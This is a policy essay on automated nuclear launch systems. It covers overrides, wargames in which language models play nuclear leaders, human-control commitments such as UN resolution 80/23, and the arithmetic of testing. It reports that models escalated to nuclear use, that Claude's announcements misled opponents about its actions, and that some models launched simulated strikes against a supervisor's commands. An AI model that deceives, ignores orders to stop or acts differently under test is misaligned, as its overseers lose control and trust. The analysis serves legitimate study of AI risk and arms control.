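An override makes an automatic system safer but its threats less believable. If Putin could cancel the launch, NATO would have reason to expect him to, since a nuclear strike on Britain could provoke one on Russia. His threat would again depend on a human decision, which is the weakness that automation was supposed to remove. If he could not cancel it, the threat would be stronger, but a flock of birds or a software fault could register as strike aircraft and start a nuclear war that he did not want.

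Suppose that Putin would use the override in time in 90% of cases, whether the alarm was real or false. The override would cut mistaken launches by 90%, but it would also cut the chance of a launch after NATO crossed the line by 90%. To keep the threat strong and the system safe, he would have to cancel nearly every false alarm and almost no real one. He would need time, good information and the will to strike once he knew that the alarm was real, and if he had all three, he would have little need for an automated system.

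The second study gives only a hint of how much an override would weaken a threat. After Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence that gave the computer the final decision, members of the public still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to help Estonia became uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz did not tell participants that an override existed, and the two samples were different, so the change in wording may not explain the result. A better test would vary whether participants were told that Putin could stop the system.

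A leader might keep the override secret, so that the adversary would fear a machine nobody could stop while the leader could still stop it. But every leader who makes automated threats has this option, so adversaries would learn to suspect a secret override. In a crisis, the leader might also need to reveal the override to assure a frightened adversary that a technical fault would not start a war. Revealing it would end the bluff, and the adversary might still not believe the assurance.

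The conflict is much less severe for a system meant only to retaliate after a decapitation strike. Its threat applies only if the leader is dead, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a living leader could have called it off. Such a system can still deter even if leaders can override it while they are alive and connected to it. A coercive system has to bind a leader who is alive, unharmed and able to reconsider. If a government boasted that nobody, not even its own leader in peacetime, could stop its automatic system, other states would have good reason to suspect that the system was meant for more than survival.

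## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz tested, the computer had a fixed trigger and would launch if sensors detected certain events. A state could instead give a general AI model all the available evidence and tell it to launch only if it judges that the state's survival is at stake. The model could consider things no designer had listed, such as a ceasefire announcement. But engineers can check a fixed trigger against a list of sensor readings, while the model's decisions would depend on how it interprets "survival" in situations nobody has written down.

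The closest evidence comes from large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write plans and arguments. Researchers have had these models play leaders or advisers in simulated nuclear crises. In several experiments, the models used nuclear weapons when the state's survival was not at stake, although results vary widely with the design of the game.

### Payne's tournament

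In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

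In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. This figure may slightly overstate how many games included a nuclear strike, because Payne counted every action at or above that level, and two of the higher options are threats against cities rather than launches. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two occurred when random accidents built into the game escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

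Payne's prompts did not specify when the models could use nuclear weapons. Each leader had a broad doctrine, such as "flexible response", and every option was available from the first turn. Only two of the seven scenarios put the state's survival at stake. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios, and the table shows how far it escalated in each.

| Scenario | What was at stake | Deadline | Highest level GPT-5.2 reached in its games |
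|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | Allies' confidence | None | Nuclear warnings to a demonstration explosion |
| Power transition (two versions) | Standing among the great powers | None | Moving weapons forward to one tactical strike |
| Resource race | Rare-earth mining rights | 15 turns | One tactical strike to several |
| Standoff | A strategic territory | 12 turns | A threat against cities to a final warning |
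| Regime survival | The government and national independence | 20 turns | Several tactical strikes to an all-out attack (by accident) |
| First strike | National survival | 15 turns | A final warning to an all-out attack (by accident) |

In one resource race, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and fired a tactical nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It won the game, but defeat would have meant losing only a mining concession. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini threatened to launch its strategic weapons at the enemy's population centres.

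GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Both survival scenarios had deadlines, so Payne's results cannot separate the effect of a threat to survival from that of a deadline. But GPT-5.2 did use nuclear weapons under a deadline when survival was not at stake, and the other models did so even without a deadline. None of the nine games without deadlines put survival at stake, yet eight of them reached the level of a tactical strike. The ninth, which GPT-5.2 played against itself, was the only one of all 21 games that did not.

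The models came closer to limiting all-out attacks to threats to a state's survival, since all three such attacks occurred in survival scenarios. But only one attack was deliberate, so this is very little evidence.

That attack came in the first-strike scenario, whose prompt warned that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Both players apparently received this warning before either had acted, so it was false at the start, but it helped to create the threat it described. When Gemini played GPT-5.2, both escalated. By turn 4 Gemini's reasoning described an opponent already using nuclear weapons, and Gemini chose an all-out attack.

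Claude received the same warning in a game against Gemini. Its response cited "significant gaps" in the intelligence, and its first move was to return its forces to their original positions. Gemini then eased off too. Claude's response resembles Petrov's doubts about the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, although Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached Petrov's conclusion. Unlike a fixed trigger, which produces the same response to the same readings, two models responded to the same warning in opposite ways.

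The models' stated reasons for using nuclear weapons were mostly about reputation and advantage. Claude wrote that a limited strike would show that "conventional defeat will not be accepted passively", and when playing a declining power, it wrote that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere. GPT-5.2 described its strikes as controlled and limited to military targets. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for nuclear use, but a deadline can overcome it. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

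The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Once a crisis had become serious, 60% to 70% of Claude's actions were more aggressive than those it had announced. Claude was trying to mislead an opponent, so it might be more candid with its operators, but they would be unwise to rely on what it told them about how far it would escalate.

### Earlier and contrary results

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had found escalation, sometimes sudden, in all five of the much older models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models ran imaginary nations that could trade, exchange messages, mount cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Few runs ended in nuclear use, but a nuclear strike was an available action even in some simulations that involved only a cyberattack, which need not threaten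 a state's survival.

Later simulations raised doubts about the override. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes models that launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These results apparently come from 14,400 simulations by Xu and colleagues in 2025. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that stronger reasoning often increased the danger in those simulations. If a model can disregard an order to stop, the override has to be a switch or a lock outside the model.

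Two studies from 2026 found much more restraint than Payne did. In the first, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson had models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

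The new goal did not put either state's survival at greater risk. If League and Dawson are right that goals drive escalation, a survival limit could fail because of the other orders a model receives. A model ordered to win the war and to use nuclear weapons only for survival might start treating defeat as a threat to survival. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they cannot tell whether their first games were calmer than Payne's because the models had no set goals or because they could choose their moves freely.

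*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study. It put 76 crisis scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions, with a real nuclear-armed state as the decision-maker. The models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

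Like Payne's prompts, these questions included no rule on when nuclear use was permitted. But some versions added a sentence saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and another raising the option of a nuclear strike. A model that kept to a survival limit should choose nuclear options much more often when these sentences were added. For five of the eight models, they made no significant difference. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek, which counts nuclear threats as well as use.

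Jensen and colleagues never used the survival sentence without the one about a nuclear strike, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Some scenarios were also already grave. In one, conventional attacks had destroyed half of the state's nuclear weapons, so the survival sentence may have added little.

The name of the country mattered more. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine, but a limit based on survival should not depend so heavily on which state's survival is at stake. The models' answers also varied between runs. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues also cite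 Touchent, who found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

The gap between "under 2%" and "95%" is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues' figure is a share of single answers, while Payne's is a share of whole games. Payne's models made about 650 choices and reached the level of a tactical strike 28 times before a game's final turn. Even if both players had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices.

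A launch system would have to keep reassessing the situation, which makes it more like a game than a questionnaire. If a model reassessed once a minute, wrongly chose to launch 1% of the time, and gave independent answers, it would have a 45% chance of launching within an hour. Real answers would not be fully independent, since the model would see much the same evidence each minute, but an error rate that is low on single questions can still be far too high for a system that runs continuously.

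### Human players

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human players the same scenarios as the models. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. That game had no nuclear options, so it offers little evidence of how either group would treat a survival limit.

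In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Keay supplied a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its state was in danger of collapse. Keay had reached a similar conclusion from exercises with human players.

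The agreement is less independent than it seems, because the model could draw on material from wargames. But if Keay is right, a survival limit would forbid nuclear use when leaders are most likely to want it. Leaders losing a war would then be tempted to loosen the model's instructions.

People also start nuclear wars in games. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Yet no leader has used nuclear weapons in a real crisis since 1945. People may be more careful when the weapons are real, or, as Payne suggests, no crisis may yet have put leaders under enough pressure to use them.

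### How much the games can show

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models show how those models behave, but not how people would act in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict a president's decisions, but they are still relevant to whether a model could be trusted with a launch, because that depends on the model's behaviour.

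Panda and Reddie suggest that the models may have escalated because of the texts they learned from. The classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and few writers discuss how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model that learned from these texts could misjudge when states would really use the weapons. League and Dawson's results suggest that the game's goals caused the escalation instead, but they concede that their few runs can't rule out either explanation. Both could apply to a model in a launch system, which would have goals and would have learned from much the same texts.

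A more damaging objection is that Payne's game rewarded escalation. The regime-survival prompt included the statement that "all options must be considered", and the scoring gave territory to the more aggressive side. Games with deadlines ended at the deadline, so neither side could respond to a nuclear strike on the last turn. GPT-5.2's reasoning took this into account, noting that there was "no future turn to recover". A real crisis would continue after such a strike, probably with retaliation.

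The objection weakens any claim about how often a model would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. It gives less reason to think a survival limit would hold, because real crises also involve ultimatums and alarming intelligence, and an enemy could write some of the messages the model reads. Payne mainly warns that a model can seem restrained in one setting and become aggressive in another. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames with language models should for now serve only as stress tests of models that influence decisions. A game in which a model breaks a limit is useful evidence against the model, but many games without a violation would not prove it safe.

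No state is known to have given a language model launch authority, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can also raise the risk through human decision-makers, by speeding up a crisis, flooding them with information and amplifying their blind spots. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes any use of AI to make nuclear decisions, and gives a similar reason for the multiple-choice study that the company carried out with researchers at CSIS. This concern is sound, but it applies to models that advise officials, who can reject bad advice. A model with its own launch authority would not need an official's agreement.

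### Telling an exercise from an attack

The models may also have been more willing to use nuclear weapons because they treated the simulation as a game. GPT-5.2's remarks about turns suggest that it did, at least in part. If so, the simulations may exaggerate what a model would do in a real war. They would also be a poor way to test a launch system, since a model could behave well in a test and badly in a war, or the reverse.

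A launch system would itself have to distinguish drills from attacks, and it would spend nearly all its time in drills. It could mistake a drill for an attack. In 1979, exercise data at NORAD briefly made officers fear that a real attack was under way. The system could also fail to respond to a real attack because it classified it as a drill.

A drill could also lead to a real launch. Suppose operators told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the weapons. If the model discounted evidence that the situation was real, it could fire the missiles while treating the launch as part of the exercise.

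Operators could label every drill as a drill, but an enemy who learned to forge the label could stop the system from responding to a real attack. Without labels, the model would have to treat every drill as a possible war. The operators would then have to disconnect it from the weapons for each drill, and the state would have no automatic retaliation until they reconnected it.

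## Promises of human control: US law, the US–China statement and the UN resolution

A state that gave a language model launch authority would be doing what several nuclear powers have promised not to do. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over all nuclear command systems. None of these texts makes an exception for threats to a state's survival. But they cover different stages of a launch, and hardly any has legal force. Some of the wordings would let a government run an automatic retaliation system and still claim to have kept its promise.

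### From the decision alone to the whole launch

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning and advice a president receives, and "executing" covers the steps between the order and the launch. The mention of ending nuclear use is unusual. It would matter for a slow weapon like Poseidon, which could arrive after a ceasefire.

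The word "critical" weakens the promise because the review doesn't list which actions it covers. If software sorts thousands of sensor readings and passes ten of them to a duty officer, the officer is in the loop, but the software determines what the officer sees. The Pentagon could treat the sorting as critical and put a person in charge of it, or treat it as routine.

France and Britain used almost the same words in a 2022 paper they wrote with the United States for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions about using nuclear weapons, but did not mention decisions to stop using them.

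The promise by Presidents Biden and Xi is much narrower. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That promise would allow software to assess the warning, draft the options and fire the missiles, as long as a person made the decision to fire. However, it is the only one of these promises that two rival nuclear powers made together.

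A month later, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress set out a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). The policy also protects the checks that an order is genuine. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presents this as something Biden and Xi had also agreed on, but the overlap is small because the two presidents spoke about making the decision, while section 1638 is about carrying it out.

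Congress allowed AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the relevant section of the law.

An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have gone further on the launch itself by barring federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2023, but Congress never passed it. The sponsors defined such control as control over targets and the time, place and manner of use, which is close to the distinction between when, where and whether.

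The table sets these texts beside the General Assembly's resolution 80/23.

| Text | Warning | Decision | Execution | Stopping | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Assumes that the president decides | Yes, where "critical" | Covers decisions to end nuclear use | Policy, which a later government can replace |
| French and British promise, 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Assumes a "sovereign" decision | Yes, where "critical" | Not mentioned | Policy |
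| Autonomous-launch bill, 2023 | No | Targets, time, place and manner | Yes | Not mentioned | None, because it did not pass |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | Political statement |
| Section 1638, 2024 | No | Assumes that the president decides | Yes | Not mentioned | In a statute, but only as a statement of policy |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Implied by "oversight" | Not binding |

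Section 1638 is the only text in the table that became law. In it, Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, which is weaker than Encode's claim that the section "ensures" human control. The section includes no penalty and no limit on spending. The 2023 bill would have made it illegal for officials to pay for a forbidden system, and Congress could have enforced that rule through the budget it already controls.

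Later defence acts have dealt with AI more generally. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. It singles out as most notable a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. Committee drafts of the 2027 act include provisions on autonomous weapons.

AI is increasingly being used in the stages that the narrower promises leave out. In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association quoted the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Scharre and Depp's account that the Pentagon gives nuclear operations low priority for AI could still be right, since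 much of a headquarters' data has nothing to do with launching missiles. But a promise that covers only the president's decision would not limit the command's use of AI to interpret data.

### What the General Assembly demanded

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had introduced in draft. The Assembly "demands" that people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

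The Assembly did not define control or oversight. In ordinary usage, a person controls a system by determining what it does, and oversees it by watching and being able to step in. Because the demand is for both, an officer who could only watch a launch would not meet it, nor would a leader who gave an order but could not see what the system then did with it. On this reading, the demand covers being able to override the system as well as give it orders. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, list the definition of control and the test for oversight among the questions states still have to answer.

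The demand applies to all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence", so it also covers older kinds of automation. The call to publish covers only systems that contain AI. RSIS defines AI in this setting as software trained on large amounts of data, not programs that follow fixed rules. Perimeter's checks for light, radiation and pressure date from the 1980s and would not count as AI under this definition. Russia could therefore leave Perimeter out of the policy that the Assembly asked for and still publish it in good faith.

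The call may not apply to North Korea, for a different reason. In treaty language, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If the Assembly used the term that way, it did not ask North Korea, the only state with a law on automatic nuclear strikes, to publish anything.

The Assembly asked states to inform other countries about their safeguards "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could comply without giving away secrets. An enemy would learn almost nothing from a published statement that a person must approve every launch, unlike from a list of trigger conditions, but other governments would also have little to check.

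The resolution isn't binding, despite the verb "demands". It makes no exception for a state in danger of destruction, and the only survival it mentions is humankind's. It therefore doesn't address the question that the International Court of Justice left open in 1996, which was whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival is at stake.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

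The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, the remaining nuclear powers, abstained. The resolution quotes with approval the promises of the United States, France, Britain and China, but the first three voted against it and China abstained.

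Russia gave its reasons at a First Committee meeting the day before the scheduled vote (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Its delegate said that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from wider questions of strategic stability, and that the countries with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss it. The delegate also called the resolution premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control, so any promise would be open to conflicting interpretations.

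According to RSIS, France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the ways AI could improve nuclear command systems, and China's reasons were similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, as well as how much states differ in how they run those systems and what they disclose. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes.

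The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions opportunities only for disarmament, such as better verification, and omits the argument that warning could become more accurate. But the complaint can't fully explain a vote against the resolution, because Australia also wanted more balance and a reference to the opportunities, and it voted in favour.

RSIS argues more convincingly that these governments wanted to avoid even a non-binding text that might create expectations about their behaviour. The voting record supports this. States voted separately on only two paragraphs. One concerned the technical limits of AI, including hallucinations (false outputs that look plausible), and the other merely put the subject on the next session's agenda. Eight states in the Assembly voted against discussing it again. States did not vote separately on the demand for human control, so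 it is unclear from the record whether any government would have opposed that demand by itself.

The American vote also fits a wider change in policy. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution on military AI in general, but in 2025 opposed a similar one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. A government with that objection might reject a UN text on human control even if it agreed with the principle.

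Russia's objection about definitions is the best one, even if it was also convenient. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing conventional autonomous weapons in Geneva without agreeing on what those weapons are. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how most states had come to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" by 2025, but still disagreed about whether the law already required it. Austria and Pakistan thought it did, while the United States considered the phrase only useful guidance. But the lack of a definition is a reason to write one, and the resolution asked states to develop the common understandings that Russia said were missing.

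### Talks in 2026

The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The session also returned to conventional autonomous weapons, with a resolution that 163 states supported (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In April 2026, the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* called the nuclear resolution a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

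The Geneva talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep working on rules for autonomous weapons until 2028, but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons. Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The United States and China have discussed AI since the Lima statement, but the most recent public step does not extend their promise on nuclear weapons. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed to a proposal from the previous month for an alert system through which the two countries could warn each other of AI problems that threaten national security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) quotes Geiss as warning that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear domain. An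 alert system could help if an AI fault looked like an attack, but it would not stop either country from automating its response.

Geiss also said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the institute's new centre on AI and security. So governments that voted against resolution 80/23, or abstained, are willing to fund non-binding discussion of the subject. The United States and Russia have no arms control treaty to which they could add a rule on launch systems, because New START, the last limit on their arsenals, expired early in 2026.

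On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Unlike resolution 80/23, their declaration mentions early-warning systems. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

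### Arrangements that would fit the wording

A promise of human control does not specify how recently the person must have decided or how much they must have known. Four arrangements show how widely both can vary while the promise is still kept.

| Arrangement | US–China statement | 2022 promises on "informing and executing" | Section 1638 | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer fires under advance orders | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
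| A president decides after only software has assessed the warning | Fits | Breaks it, if the assessment is "critical" | Fits | Probably breaks it |
| A president orders a strike and software carries out every later step | Fits | Breaks it | Breaks it | Probably breaks it |
| A leader switches on a system that later fires by itself | Arguably fits | Breaks it | Probably breaks it | Breaks the demand for control, unless switching it on counts |

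Predelegation complies with all of these texts because a person still decides whether to launch. Even the Furtherance orders of the 1960s would have complied, although they could have required a full nuclear response to a small or accidental attack. A government can therefore keep people in control without limiting nuclear use to threats to the state's survival.

The last arrangement in the table matters most for automatic retaliation. A government that ran such a system could claim that it was consistent with the promise made in Lima, using Lowther and McGiffin's argument that the leader has already decided. It could also tell the General Assembly that the system did not "autonomously initiate" anything, because a leader had started the system.

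Section 1638 is harder to get around. It calls for human actions in the *execution* of a president's decision, so the decision cannot itself be the required action. But a lawyer could argue that officers took those actions weeks before the attack, when they loaded the president's choices into the computer or connected it to the missiles. The section doesn't state that the actions must come after the attack.

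The Geneva talks have run into the same difficulty. Bruun and colleagues report that India and Israel asked whether people must exercise control when they design a weapon, deploy it or use it, or at all three stages. If control at deployment were enough, a leader could meet the requirement by switching on an automatic system at the start of a crisis.

A bunker crew that must turn a key whenever a checklist is complete also takes a positive human action, and so does a president who approves the only option on a screen. To exclude these cases, a text would have to require that the person be free to refuse and have enough information to decide whether to refuse.

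Definitions developed for conventional weapons may not cover nuclear systems at all. States commonly describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that do all three. Perimeter passes a launch order to missiles that already have their targets, so a fully automatic version might not count as an autonomous weapon under the narrower definition, even though it could start a nuclear strike without human intervention.

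### An absolute ban or a narrow exception

If states tried to turn these promises into a treaty, one draft could ban any system that can launch a nuclear weapon without a further human decision. A second could include the same ban but let such a system act when the state's survival is at stake.

Supporters of the exception could argue that a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war may refuse an absolute ban, or sign it and build the system in secret. They could point to the prohibition treaty, an absolute rule that achieves little because the states it is aimed at will not join. An exception could persuade those states to join and attach conditions to launch, such as nuclear explosions on the state's own soil, a waiting period and an override that works for as long as communications do. Support is growing in Geneva for a similar compromise, which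 would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

The exception might also prevent some mistakes. If Yarynich was right that a guaranteed counterstrike helps leaders wait out a doubtful warning, a ban that removed the guarantee could make them quicker to fire.

The first problem is who would judge that the exception applied. A leader could make that judgment in advance, by switching the system on when the state seemed to be in danger. But this would require a forecast, and frightened governments are bad at forecasting. If other Soviet officials saw the early 1980s as Kataev's department did, they could have claimed the exception for years even though no attack came.

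If the machine judged whether the state's survival was threatened, nobody would check that judgement before the launch, and the limit would be only as reliable as the sensors or the model. An outside body could not act in the time available. The International Court of Justice took a year and a half to give its opinion on nuclear weapons, and still did not say what counts as a threat to survival.

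That leaves an officer in a bunker, an aircraft or a submarine. If an officer is alive and can judge whether the state's survival is at stake, the government can give that officer the authority to launch instead of relying on a machine. The exception is useful only when nobody in the chain of command can act. That is very unlikely for a state with submarines at sea, but a state with a few land-based missiles and one command centre has more reason to worry about it.

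An exception would have effects long before any war. To use an automatic system in an emergency, a state would have to build it, connect it to the weapons, test it and train people to run it, all of which would be legal in peacetime. An inspector who found the system could not call it a violation, because permitted and forbidden systems would differ only in their settings. Under an absolute ban, the connection between the sensors and the weapons would itself be evidence of a breach, although it would be hard to find.

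"Survival" would also be easy to stretch, for example to cover annexed territory, and the state's own officials would decide how far.

An absolute ban has a similar weakness, because a government could interpret "human" and "decision" loosely instead. The ban would need more exact wording than any existing text. It could require each launch to depend on an action by a person who already knows of the attack and is free to refuse. A leader who switched on an automatic system before the attack would not satisfy this rule. A British captain with a letter of last resort would satisfy it if he could refuse, and so would an officer with predelegated authority.

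Russia could accept such a ban and keep Perimeter, along with whatever calming effect Yarynich saw in it, if a crew still takes the last step in the system and is free to refuse. The United States, Britain, France and China have already made promises without a survival exception, so they would mainly have to agree to firmer wording.

The absolute ban is the better draft, mostly because the exception depends on judging whether the state's survival is threatened, at a time when reliable judgment is least likely. But a state that obeyed the ban might fail to retaliate if an attack killed or cut off everyone with launch authority, and an enemy might be tempted to try such an attack. Governments can reduce that risk by giving more officers launch authority, but each additional officer could mistake a false alarm for an attack or exceed their orders, as Admiral Felt reportedly did in the Pacific.

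## Checking that a limit holds: tests, reviews and inspection

Whether governments ban automatic launch outright or allow it when a state's survival is at stake, somebody has to check that the launch system follows the rule. The state's own leaders can order tests, read the code and question the crews. A rival government wants the same assurance but can do almost none of this, and the details that would convince it could also help it attack.

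### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose borrowing a method from nuclear power regulators, who also have to guard against disasters too rare to measure directly. American regulators originally told reactor owners which safety features to install. From 1975, researchers estimated how likely each chain of failures was, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a target for the result: less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. The commission compares this approach to a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver or an automatic device opens it.

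Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on similar targets for nuclear command systems. Their example is a ceiling of 1 in 10 million per year on the chance of an accidental launch. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it.

In one of their examples, an AI system invents data about an attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happens once a year. Backup systems miss 1 in 100 of these errors, officers pass on 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the president orders a launch on 1 in 1,000 of the warnings that get that far. The risk of a mistaken launch is then

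1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million per year

This fault alone would bring the risk up to the ceiling. An automatic retaliation system would remove the officers and the president from the chain, so with the same figures it would launch by mistake about once a century. If leaders switched it on for only one month in every ten years, the risk would fall to about 1 in 12,000 per year, still more than 800 times the ceiling. Engineers would need other safeguards to replace the people, such as requiring the system to detect nuclear explosions on the state's own soil before it launches.

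Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that each safeguard's rate stays the same whatever has already gone wrong. If officers trusted the AI so much that they passed on 1 in 10 of its errors instead of 1 in 100, the risk would rise tenfold. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods are weak at measuring human and organisational failures, which is partly why reactor regulators still insist on layers of backup. They accept that states might find the risk impossible to quantify, or decide that even 1 in 10 million was too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

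A ceiling on accidents would not by itself restrict a system to threats to the state's survival. If the system correctly detected one nuclear explosion at a remote base and fired as its rule required, the launch would not be an accident. The state would have to count such launches as failures too, which would require an exact definition of a threat to its survival.

### The arithmetic of testing

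Estimates of this kind need evidence, and the obvious source is testing. Let *p* be the chance that a system wrongly launches in one trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a wrong launch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*

For a failure rate of 1 in a million, this comes to 2,995,731 trials. If the system fails once during testing, the testers need about 4.7 million.

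| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one simulation a second | Time at one crew exercise a day |
|---|---|---|---|
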